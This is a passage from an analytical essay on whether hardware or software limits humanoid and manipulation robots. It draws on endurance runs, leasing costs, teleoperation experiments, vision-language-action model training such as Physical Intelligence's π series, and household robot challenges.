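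Several long runs in 2026 seem more encouraging. Figure livestreamed its robots turning packages so that the barcodes faced down. It had planned to stop after eight hours, but the run lasted 200, and heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports no hardware failures. According to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, a conveyor belt in Figure's own building kept returning the same packages to the robots. They handled about one every three seconds and occasionally dropped a bag.

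The robots took turns during the 200 hours of sorting, so each one worked for much less than that. According to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*, Figure also said that a robot with a fault could leave for maintenance and another would take its place. News reports from different days mention five names (Bob, Frank, Gary, Rose and Jim), so more than three robots may have taken part.

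Even a perfect run of 200 hours proves little about rare faults. If failures occur at random and the mean time between them is M hours, the chance of running t hours without one is e^(−t/M). A robot that failed every 67 hours on average would still have a 5% chance of completing the run. IIoT World (2026) reports that another humanoid, AGIBOT's G2, worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours with a 99.9% success rate. If each attempt took 30 seconds, it failed about once every eight hours.

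Large fleets reveal faults that short tests can miss. A fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 hours has a 96% chance of not appearing in a 200-hour test, but it would occur roughly every two days among 350 robots working eight hours a day. Figure, which has built more than 350 of its newest model, says that running more robots for longer exposed failures it had never seen in a small fleet. It now puts each new robot through thousands of squats, shoulder presses and other exercises to find weak parts before delivery. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, according to GeekWire, so the company probably knows a lot about how often they fail.

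### Robots that fall when the power fails

An industrial arm usually stops safely if someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls because it needs its motors to stay balanced. A dead battery, an overheated motor or a loose cable can also make it fall at any moment.

The danger from a fall rises steeply with a robot's size. The energy released is the robot's mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. If its centre of mass dropped by 80 cm, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, roughly the same as a 20 kg sack dropped from five metres.

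Agility has kept its working robots in enclosures, away from people, but Digit 5 is meant to work outside them. When someone comes near, it can stop, move away or sit down, and Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos para trabajar* (2026) adds that it can switch off its motors once seated. This makes a planned stop safe, but the robot needs power to sit. Agility expects general sales to begin by the end of 2027.

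Other companies have changed the body instead. 1X made its home robot light and springy so that it would do less harm if it fell, though it still excludes families with young children from its trials. Many makers use wheels, which keep a robot upright without power and cost less than legs. Wheeled robots can't climb stairs, but they may not need to in a warehouse with level floors.

### The cost of an hour's work

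Digit 5 costs about $200,000 to buy or $8,500 a month to lease, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). Leasing it for five years would cost $510,000, and the purchase price is 39% of that. The rest presumably pays for maintenance, support and the company's risk. This fits the historical pattern in which the robot itself accounts for well under half the cost of using it.

Suppose the lease covers everything, and that employing a person costs $25 an hour. A Digit that works one shift a day, 21 days a month, provides about 155 hours of work. One that works 20 hours every day provides 600. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour then depends on the robot's speed:

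| Robot's speed compared with a person's | One shift a day | 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $55 | $14 |
| 50% | $109 | $28 |
| 30% | $182 | $47 |

UBTech's Walker S2, another humanoid, was 30–50% as productive as a person on selected tasks, according to Financial Times figures in Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026). At that level of productivity, a robot priced like Digit would cost more than a person even if it worked almost around the clock.

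Doubling the robot's speed saves as much per task as halving its price. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects the price of a humanoid to fall from roughly $200,000 to $50,000, but not until 2050. Speed can improve much sooner. A robot from the Chinese company Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box in a pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, and Galbot told Understanding AI that its newer deployments were twice as fast.

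Unreliability also costs money. Suppose a Digit works at full human speed for 20 hours a day, but someone must spend five minutes helping it whenever it gets stuck. If this happens once an hour, the cost of an hour of useful work rises from $14 to $18. If it happens six times an hour, the robot loses half its working time and the cost reaches $53. A bad grasp costs as much as a loose cable if both take equally long to fix, so software that prevented most bad grasps could make the same machine worth leasing.

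Some forecasts look optimistic by this arithmetic. Interesting Engineering cites a Citigroup estimate that an industrial humanoid could pay for itself in as little as 36 weeks. To do that, a $200,000 robot working 20 hours every day would have to save almost $40 an hour after running costs. A much cheaper robot could meet the target more easily.

### Capability or deployment

For robots that work indoors near a charger, batteries, wear and cost limit deployment rather than capability. A free robot with an endless battery and parts that never wore out could work longer and in more places, but it wouldn't gain new skills, such as peeling an orange. The danger of falling also limits deployment by restricting where a robot may work, more so in homes than in fenced-off parts of factories.

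Heat can limit either. If the job consists of many short tasks, a hot robot can hand over to a cool one. Three G1s, which cost $48,000 in total, could keep the job going without a pause if each worked for 5 minutes and then rested for 10. That is less than a quarter of the price of one Digit 5. But the robots can't take turns halfway through a single long effort, such as holding a heavy pipe in place while someone welds it. If the motors can't sustain the torque for long enough, P4 is strictly true of that task, and a better policy can help only if it finds a way to hold the pipe that needs less torque.

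## What a robot can do with a person at the controls

One way to test whether a robot's body is good enough for a task is to have a person control it, with the hardware unchanged. If the person succeeds where the robot's own software fails, the arms and hands were adequate and something else caused the failure. Such a trial therefore tests P3, the premise that recognition and planning were the algorithmic obstacles that mattered.

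Russ Tedrake says people who blame the hardware are making excuses. He told Quanta Magazine that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls them, for instance by teleoperation. Tedrake himself develops learned control software, which he thinks robots lack.

One writer in the forum thread about robotics bottlenecks imagines a cheap program that could control a robot as well as an ordinary person could with the same sensors and hours of practice. The writer thinks that making such robots would immediately become hugely profitable, and that billions would be at work within a few years. The writer is probably Steve Byrnes, who argues along similar lines in a comment on an engineering newsletter. He suggests there that the price of a teleoperated robot is a better guide to hardware costs than the price of an autonomous one, because the makers of autonomous robots have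 to spread the expense of developing algorithms over a small number of machines.

### Housework, drinks and surgery

An early example is PR1, a two-armed robot on wheels. The students Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger built it at Stanford as the forerunner of Willow Garage's PR2, according to the university's *Personal Robotics*. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos from around 2008 in which the robot unloads a dishwasher, cleans up a room and brings someone a beer, apparently under a person's control. Stanford gives no times or success rates, so the videos show only that the arms and grippers could do each job once.

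The PR2 robot has a better record. *Mobile Manipulation Through An Assistive Home Robot*, by Ciocarlie, Hsiao and colleagues, describes how Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and cannot speak, operated one in his home. He moved a cursor with his head and clicked with his thumb. From the living room, he sent the robot to the kitchen, where it opened and closed a cabinet, opened a drawer, took out a towel and brought it back to him. The first attempt succeeded and took 54 minutes.

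Driving took up more than half of that time, because a timing fault between the robot's laser scanner and its computers had disabled most of the automatic navigation. Evans took 11 minutes to close the cabinet by pushing the door with the robot's forearm, which none of the robot's programs had been designed to do.

Evans also took objects from a shelf too crowded for the robot's automatic grasping software. When he dragged the gripper all the way to each object, he picked up one object in the first ten-minute run and two in the second. When he chose only the final grip and let software plan the arm's path, he picked up five, three and two objects in three runs. The samples are very small, but he used the same arm and gripper in all five runs.

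Operators with two good hands can do much finer work. With ALOHA, the two-armed system that cost less than $20,000, operators threaded a zip tie and juggled a table tennis ball. Its successor, Mobile ALOHA, put a similar pair of arms on a wheeled base, and operators cooked and cleaned with it in the developers' videos. In *JOIN* (2026), a study of two-armed robots that help people with disabilities, an expert operator succeeded in all 20 trials and was faster on every task than the partly autonomous systems.

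The most famous case is Tesla's party near Los Angeles in October 2024, where its Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg (2024) reported that employees elsewhere controlled some of the robots' actions, although the robots walked on their own. Ludlow and Welch (2024) reported in *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* that one investor who had praised the robots later admitted he had been "fooled".

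Understanding AI concludes that Tesla's hardware was good enough to tend a bar but its software wasn't. The claim about hardware is reasonable, although nobody has published how long each drink took or how many the robots spilled. The claim about software is less certain. Fortune (2025) mentions a report that Tesla may have used operators because Elon Musk asked for the robots late, in which case the software might have been able to do the job with more preparation.

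Surgical robots are the most successful teleoperated machines. Surgeons have used the da Vinci, which moves small instruments inside the patient, in millions of operations. It shows what good hardware can do, but its success isn't evidence that cheap hardware can do as much, because it costs far more than a household robot could and its instruments are made for surgery.

Most comparisons between robotic and manual surgery change the instrument as well as the method of control. Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* by having a robot hold the same instrument that people used by hand. Sixteen people, three of them experienced eye surgeons, steered it to targets inside a simulated eye. Everyone reached all five targets without injuring the retina or lens, both by hand and through the robot. But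 the robot trials took three times as long and involved 3.5 times as many separate movements.

Some of the delay came from limits the researchers had set on the robot's speed and range. Participants were also still getting faster after four practice trials. Everyone had a perfect score, so the test was too easy to reveal small differences in safety.

### What a success proves

When Evans fetched the towel, the robot carried out a series of motor commands. A program that sent the same commands in the same circumstances would have fetched the towel too. The hardware was therefore sufficient for that task at that very low speed.

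But a successful trial tests only the hardware that the operator used. People who operate ALOHA usually watch the arms directly, so their success doesn't show whether the robot's cameras are good enough. Evans was in another room and depended on the robot's cameras and laser scanners, so his towel is better evidence. No trial of this kind tests whether the on-board computer is fast enough to run a good policy, because the operator makes most of the decisions that the policy would make. Short trials don't test durability either. The operator of the G1 in the *TWIST* experiments could control its whole body, but only until the motors overheated.

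### Why a failure proves little

When an operator fails at a task, the control interface may be the cause. The screen may not show depth, the controls may not move each finger separately, and the operator usually can't feel the object. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that operators who never touch the objects can't use the contact strategies people normally rely on, and that this makes their recordings less useful for training.

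Software can sometimes control a robot hand better than human operators can. In *Mana* (2026), operators used a robot hand to try to work tools with moving parts. They succeeded in about 30% of attempts to grasp tongs and in none with clothespins or syringes, mainly because they couldn't control the force precisely enough. A learned system succeeded in about 70% of attempts across the types of tool. The hand could therefore do more than the operators' results suggested, including hold a clothespin.

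Koh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-Mouse*, tested how much difference the set-up makes. Eight people used a robot hand to move a ball, put a nail in a hole and hammer a nail. In half the trials the robot hand was strapped to the operator's forearm, and in the other half it was on a robot arm a short distance away. These are the averages for three different control devices:

| | Hand on the operator's forearm | Hand on a robot arm |
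|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 96% | 74% |
| Putting a nail in a hole | 55% | 11% |
| Hammering | 76% | 54% |
| Average time, successful attempts | 11 seconds | 19 seconds |

The fingers were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. The robot arm may explain some of it, since it replaced the operator's own arm. Koh and colleagues then trained policies on recordings from the forearm set-up and ran them with the hand on another robot arm. The policies put the nail in the hole in 50% of trials and hammered successfully in 95%, compared with 17.5% and 60% for remote operators using the best of the three devices. These results show that the remote operators hadn't reached the hand's limits, though the arms and starting positions were too different for a strict comparison between people and software.

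A failure is more informative when its cause is clearly mechanical. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2025) describes a teleoperated hand that was too weak to lift a plate, a bowl or a power drill, and could barely hold a small football. A better interface might have helped the operator find a more secure grip, but it couldn't have made the hand stronger.

### Bare hands, hand-held grippers and remote control

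Researchers can separate the limits of a robot's hand from those of the interface by timing the same task done in several ways. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), one person spent 15 minutes arranging cups with a bare hand, 15 with a hand-held, robot-style gripper, and 15 controlling a robot with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists. With the hand-held gripper, the person could still see the cups directly and feel some of the forces, but had only two soft fingers.

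The person worked at 48% of bare-hand speed with the gripper and less than 16% when controlling the robot remotely. If arranging the cups takes 10 seconds by hand, it takes about 21 seconds with the gripper and more than a minute by remote control. The gripper adds about 11 seconds, and the interface and robot arm together add more than 40. Some of the gripper's 11 seconds are due to its weight and bulk, not just to its having fewer fingers than a hand.

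The same person also tried tossing objects. They reached 64% of bare-hand speed with the hand-held gripper, but made no successful throws in 15 minutes with the SpaceMouse. Yet robots learned to toss objects from recordings made with the gripper, so robot arms could make the movement.

*FOMI* (2026) reports a smaller gap. In ten minutes, people using its gripper interface completed an average of 17.8 successful demonstrations without a robot and 8.4 when the interface controlled one.

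Separating the effect of the robot arm from that of the interface requires changing the interface while keeping the robot the same, which comparing a hand-held gripper with a remote robot doesn't do. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a motorised frame that fits over the operator's arms and pushes back when the robot meets resistance. The researchers timed people flipping a box upright by pressing it against a wall. A box held too loosely looks the same as one held firmly enough to flip, so feeling the force helps. With force feedback, operators were 3.3 times as productive as without it, and reached 71% of the speed of people doing the task themselves.

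*MimicTouch* (2023) compares two kinds of teleoperation with demonstrations by human fingers on a task that involves a lot of contact. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares people's own hands with four teleoperation methods on simple tasks such as picking up a pen.

| Task | Method | Speed compared with a person's own hand |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging cups | Hand-held gripper | 48% |
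| Arranging cups | SpaceMouse | under 16% |
| Flipping a box | Exoskeleton with force feedback | 71% |
| Flipping a box | Same exoskeleton without it | about 22% |
| Task in *MimicTouch* | Hand-guided teleoperation | 42% |
| Task in *MimicTouch* | SpaceMouse | 18% |
| Picking up a pen | Best of four teleoperation methods | 23% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the times in some studies include resetting the objects and the pen study excludes failures. But changing only the interface made people two to three times as fast in the box-flipping and *MimicTouch* experiments. A robot that works at a fifth of human speed under remote control may therefore have a body that can work much faster.

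The quality of the interface also affects whether people succeed. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people controlled robot hands with and without touch feedback. The feedback raised their success rates on all six tasks by 2 to 16 percentage points, including 13 points for passing an egg from place to place. *SPARK-Remote* (2025) reports that operators took much longer when they controlled a two-armed robot remotely than when they stood beside it, and that force feedback recovered some of the lost time.

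Some researchers have removed most of the interface. *DEXOP* (Fang, Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group that mechanically links a person's fingers to those of a robot hand. In tests, people using the device installed a light bulb six times as fast as by teleoperation, and only they finished a drilling task within the time limit. A robot hand can evidently do more than most teleoperators manage with it, although in these tests a human arm carried and steadied the hand.

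### Chosen tasks and slow operators

People who film teleoperated robots choose tasks that suit the robot. There is a video of PR1 bringing a beer, but none of it threading a needle. To show that robot bodies are adequate for housework in general, someone would have to list household tasks without considering what robots can do, then have skilled operators try all of them. None of the experiments described here did that. The test in which a weak hand failed to lift a plate did at least use a standard set of objects, three of which were too heavy for the hand.

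Operators are also slow, and a robot that can do a job at their pace may not be able to do it at a useful speed. Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that most robot bodies are stiffer and heavier than people's, so small errors do more damage when a robot touches something delicate. Moving slowly avoids this damage, but at human speed the same arm might need better force control, or it might have too much inertia for any controller to handle safely.

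Only part of the slowness comes from the body, however. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes 16 people collecting rocks with a robot arm. They took 48 seconds per rock with a joystick, but 18 seconds when they supervised the arm with the help of their gaze instead of steering every movement. Most of the time saved was in grasping, which fell from 28 seconds to 7.

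Speed largely determines whether the forum writer's prediction about profits is right. A leased Digit that works 20 hours a day costs about $14 an hour. If its software worked only as fast as a person controlling a robot with a SpaceMouse, 16% of human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $89. If it worked as fast as a person using the exoskeleton, 71% of human speed, the same work would cost $20, less than a worker who costs $25 an hour.

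Cheaper hardware makes the prediction more plausible. A $20,000 pair of arms that wore out after a year of 20-hour days would cost less than $3 an hour. Work that takes a person an hour would then cost $17 at the lower speed and $4 at the higher one. Installation, repairs and supervision might more than double those figures. Many cheap robots would still be profitable if their software matched a well-equipped operator, but they might not be if it only matched a badly equipped one.

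### A surgeon in thick gloves

A more serious objection is that operators' intelligence makes up for poor hardware. Evans, for example, thought of using the robot's forearm to shut a door. An operator who can't feel an egg can watch it for signs of slipping, remember how fragile eggs are and try a different grip. Software without this judgement might need a better hand to get the same result.

A surgeon who had to stitch a cut in thick winter gloves couldn't feel the thread, but would know how it should look at the right tension and could compensate by working slowly with larger instruments. If the stitches held, that would prove good stitching is possible in thick gloves, but not that more training would help a medical student more than thinner gloves would.

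With some invented success rates, the comparison might look like this:

| | Thick gloves | Thin gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Student today | 20% | 70% |
| Student after another year of training | 45% | 85% |
| Surgeon | 90% | 98% |

If the student could acquire the surgeon's skill overnight, skill would be the bottleneck, because it would add 70 percentage points while thin gloves would add 50. But if the student can only train for another year, which would add 25 points, the gloves are the bottleneck. Tedrake compares today's software with a human brain, so his argument shows how much a very large improvement in control would achieve. An engineer deciding what to work on this year needs to know how much the next improvement in software would achieve compared with a better hand.

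The objection also has a weakness, because the interface limits a remote operator in addition to the robot's crude hand. Software doesn't need that interface. It can read the joint sensors directly and adjust every finger at once, which may be why the learned system in *Mana* could handle clothespins when the operators couldn't. Software therefore doesn't need all of a person's intelligence to match a person at the controls, at least on short tasks that depend more on precise force than on improvisation.

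The operators' successes show that the robots' arms and hands are good enough to fetch a towel or serve a drink slowly, so P4, the premise that hardware falls short, is false of those parts for these tasks. The successes also count against P3. Evans's robot already had software for recognising objects and planning arm movements, but Evans still had to choose grips, correct the robot's mistaken map of obstacles and find a way to close the door.

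## What better software achieves on the same robot

A human operator has a lifetime of physical experience that no program has. A more realistic test of P3, the premise that recognition and planning were the algorithmic obstacles that mattered, is to keep the same robot and change only its software or training data. Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) do this routinely because they can retrain a model much faster than they can redesign a robot.

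### How engineers build a VLA

π0.7 is one of the best-documented VLAs (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Engineers at Physical Intelligence built it from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that was already trained on text and images. They attached a smaller network, called an action expert, which uses the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction to produce sequences of 50 movements, as π0.5 does.

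Training a VLA for a difficult task can involve four stages:

1. A vision-language model learns to connect words with images, mostly from the web.
2. The model learns to imitate people who teleoperate many kinds of robot doing many tasks. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of these recordings for a model it released in November 2025.
3. Engineers fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of recordings of one task.
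4. The robot practises the task, and reinforcement learning favours the movements that worked best.

The first stage supplies most of the VLA's ability to recognise objects. The blogger ameliakmichael argues that this part is rarely the bottleneck now, because robot developers manage with small, freely available vision-language models, and better ones don't seem to make robots much more capable.

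Imitation has two weaknesses that better recognition wouldn't fix. A policy that only copies human operators can at best match them. Its errors also build up, because a small mistake puts the gripper somewhere the operators never put it. The policy then has no good example to copy, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

### Practice on the robot

Reinforcement learning can correct both weaknesses. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a second network to estimate how much longer the robot would need to finish a task. They used its estimates to judge each stretch of movement:

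advantage = time left before − time taken − time left after

Suppose the network estimates that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds. After 10 seconds of work, the estimate should fall to 50. If it falls to 45, the advantage is 5 seconds. If the robot drops the shirt during those 10 seconds and the estimate rises to 70, the advantage is −20. The software labels movements as good or bad according to their advantage, and the policy trains on both kinds. When the robot is put to use, the engineers ask the policy for good movements only. People can also take over during practice to correct mistakes, and the software labels all their corrections as good.

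The robot had the same two arms, two-finger grippers and three cameras throughout these tests. Practice more than doubled its hourly output and roughly halved its failures, both at making espresso and at folding varied clothes. The final success rate for espresso was over 90%. If it was 80% before practice, the extra successes would explain only an eighth more drinks per hour. The average attempt must therefore also have taken little more than half as long, which means that much of the robot's slowness came from its policy.

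This took a modest amount of practice. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the output of folded T-shirts and shorts by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, and the robot's output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the original policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

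Practice produces new data, so these gains could have come from the data and not the algorithm. Amin and colleagues therefore trained other policies on the same recordings, using two established reinforcement learning methods. These policies completed far fewer items of laundry per hour, so the learning method clearly mattered as well as the data.

### One model for many tasks

The policies that practised were each fine-tuned for one type of task. Physical Intelligence has since put much of their skill into a single model.

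| Date | Model | Main advance |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | One policy trained on many tasks and several kinds of robot |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | Cleaned kitchens and bedrooms it had not seen before |
| November 2025 | π∗0.6 | Improved through practice on the robot |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Matched the specialists without separate training for each task |

In October 2026 the company began to let other developers fine-tune its latest models for their own robots.

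π0.7 learned partly from recordings of the specialists at work, including their failures. Engineers labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They then asked the finished model for fast work of the highest quality. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, and trained policies on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. With labels, the policy kept improving as they added worse recordings. Without labels, the extra data could make it worse.

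π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms in 80% of attempts, although Physical Intelligence had never recorded anyone folding laundry with them. The arms in its laundry recordings were shorter and lighter. Ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms did about as well, succeeding in 80.6% of attempts, though they would probably have improved with practice.

Businesses have tried these models too. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that an earlier model, π0.6, ran a laundry robot without human help 92% of the time. In a warehouse, it packed 165 items an hour.

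### Learning from one demonstration

Two other companies have concentrated on reducing the number of examples a robot needs. The startup Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of human movement. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* reports that GEN-1 succeeded in 99% of attempts, compared with 64% for the previous model, and worked three times as fast. *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that the data came from cheap devices that people wore and that the basic model used no robot data. Engineers still had to train it further for each task.

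In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that could skip this step for some simple tasks. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how an engineer puts a recording of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's short-term memory. The recording might show someone opening a jar with hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the task with no further training. It succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten short tasks. With five minutes of recordings per task and ten small updates to the model, the success rate rose to 83%. The updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests the model had already learned most of what it needed.

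Skild AI's S1, announced the same month, learns longer tasks from a video of a person doing them. Skild AI reports in *Introducing S1* (2026) that its robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after an employee started recording the demonstration. The company also trained two sets of policies on the same data with the same computing power, giving one set written instructions and the other a video. With 100,000 hours of training data, the policies with instructions completed 9% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, while those with a video completed 66%. Matching the single video took about 380 recorded examples of each new task.

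These figures are for individual steps, and after a failure people set things up so the robot could attempt the next one. A robot that had a 66% chance of success at each step and never retried would have about one chance in 4,000 of finishing a 20-step task. S1 often retries, and videos show it finishing unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes, but they don't show how often it fails.

### The first Humanoid Olympics

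Benjie Holson's list of 15 household tasks is a useful check on these companies, because he chose the tasks himself and expected current methods to fail at many of them. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he pointed out that robots trained by demonstration had no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm. His rules required an uncut video and allowed a robot ten times as long as he took.

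The table shows who had completed each task by January 2026. "PI" stands for Physical Intelligence.

| | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (nobody) | Self-closing pull door (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang a dress shirt (nobody) |
| Tools | Clean a window (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Use a key (PI, with both grippers) |
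| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange by hand (nobody) |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (PI) | Clean peanut butter off the gripper (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

Physical Intelligence completed its ten tasks within about three and a half months, though Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11 tasks, probably because its robot also peeled an orange, though it broke the rules by using a metal tool.

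Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter would need force feedback and that turning a sock inside out would need many fingers. Physical Intelligence used two-finger grippers and no force sensors. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He told Scientific American that the policy estimated force from wrist-camera images of the knife bending and the bread squashing.

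Physical Intelligence also tested what its earlier training on robot data had contributed. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the team fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model for the tasks without that training. This model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average, while the robot-trained model succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way. Both started with general knowledge of objects and images, so better recognition is unlikely to explain the difference.

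However, pretraining on robot data may mostly save time. Skild cites research in which policies trained from scratch matched the best fine-tuned ones once they had enough examples of a task. Getting enough examples can take tens or hundreds of hours, while most of the Olympic tasks needed less than nine.

### Gripper, sensors or policy

The failures on Holson's first list had different causes:

| Task | Difficulty | Likely limit |
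|---|---|---|
| Hang a dress shirt | The gripper was too wide for the sleeve | Gripper |
| Peel an orange by hand | The gripper could not do it, but managed with a tool | Gripper |
| Use a key with one hand | The robot needed both grippers to turn the key round | Probably gripper |
| Turn a sock inside out | The gripper's shape made this awkward, and the policy needed 176 examples | Gripper and policy |
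| Self-closing push door | Nobody had won the medal, although PI's robot managed the pull door | Probably neither |
| PI's ten completed tasks | Nearly half of attempts failed, and most tasks took 4 to 10 times as long as a person | Mostly policy |

The gripper and cameras were good enough for the ten completed tasks, at least on the successful attempts. Physical Intelligence says it could have done more to make the policies reliable. Practice had roughly halved failures and nearly doubled speed on its laundry and espresso tasks, without changes to the robot. A similar gain here would raise the success rate to about 76% and cut the time to between two and five times a person's.

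A better body might also have helped. A narrower gripper would probably have made the sock task easier, and force sensors might have let the robot spread peanut butter faster. None of the 15 tasks was clearly impossible for lack of a sensor, but the generous time limit made sensing less important.

### The harder list

Holson published 15 new tasks in January 2026, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*:

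- **Eggs:** catch a thrown egg, fry and serve one, and separate a yolk from the white.
- **Tools:** clean up spilled ketchup, hammer in a nail, and throw a yo-yo.
- **Bedroom:** make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, and put a cover on a duvet.
- **Fingertips:** open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand, and sort a hand of cards.
- **Whole body:** carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, and get into a car.

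About seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reported on 27 August that humanoids at a sporting event still struggled to hammer nails. π0.7 can replace the bag in a rubbish bin, but Holson's task also requires the robot to carry the full bag outside, down some steps and through a gate, and then pull a wheeled bin to the kerb.

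The new list demands more of the robot's body. A two-finger gripper has trouble holding a hammer level, and fixed arms can't reach around a bed. Catching an egg needs speed and a soft touch. AthenaZero, the robot that caught baseballs, was fast enough but might well have smashed an egg. By contrast, current hardware should be able to clean up ketchup, because a similar robot has already washed a greasy pan. If that task is still unsolved, the most likely reasons are that the policy isn't good enough or that nobody has tried.

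### How large is the data shortage?

MarketBeat's *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025) reports an estimate that humanoids are 100,000 years behind AI in learning from data, the same number Ken Goldberg uses. The number makes most sense as reading time. A person who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years, roughly as many as developers use to train a large language model.

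Generalist's collection of 500,000 hours would have to grow about 1,750-fold to reach 100,000 years, or 877 million hours. If it doubled every year, this would take about 11 years.

But an hour of reading and an hour of movement contain very different information. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* cites AI researcher Yann LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models were trained on. That child has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, a small fraction of the time Generalist has recorded. Children learn much more from each hour than current robots do, perhaps because they can feel what they touch and choose what to try. A better learning algorithm might therefore greatly reduce the data shortage.

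The internet has plenty of videos of people working, but Goldberg points out that they don't record the exact motions, and that reconstructing three-dimensional movement from flat images is hard. People can record data faster with hand-held grippers than by teleoperation, but the grippers are less like the robot.

More data helps robots improve, but how much depends on the method. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) says Generalist presented its first model as evidence that robots improve steadily with more data and computing power, as language models do. In Skild's tests, however, the policies with written instructions still completed only 9% of steps in unfamiliar tasks after their data had grown a hundredfold.

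### Why generalisation is still weak

Generalisation means success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, but 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The 60–80% figure may still overstate how well it generalises, because Ai and colleagues couldn't always tell whether their very large dataset contained something similar.

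Galbot's robot, which fetches boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse, generalises poorly to new products. Understanding AI reports that Galbot had to train it on each one, which took five minutes. A warehouse that added 100 products a month could manage the eight or so hours of training, but a family couldn't do this for everything it bought. Training doesn't change the robot's arm, so the need for training is a limit of software and data.

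One cause is that a policy trained on repetitive examples can learn to ignore instructions. If every recording in a kitchen shows rubbish going into the bin, the policy can predict the right movement without using the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put rubbish in the container for dirty dishes and dishes in the bin. Earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better.

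New objects can also require new movements. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved the problem of unfamiliar backgrounds. But he gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. Even if the robot recognises the buckles, it hasn't learned how to press and pull them.

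Holson estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data. If eight hours are enough for one sock on one table, other socks might take 80 hours, and other socks in other rooms 800. At that rate, 100 tasks would need 80,000 hours. Sharing data between tasks should reduce this, and variety seems to matter more than volume. π0.7 did much worse at new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data than when they removed a random 20%.

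### Three proposed remedies

Experts disagree about what to change. Tedrake argues for collecting data on a large scale and training large general models, as language-model developers did. Agrawal would rather build policies around force from the start. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that "the VLA architecture is just all wrong." He thinks both the data and the models need to change fundamentally so that robots can learn physical quantities such as force and acceleration directly.

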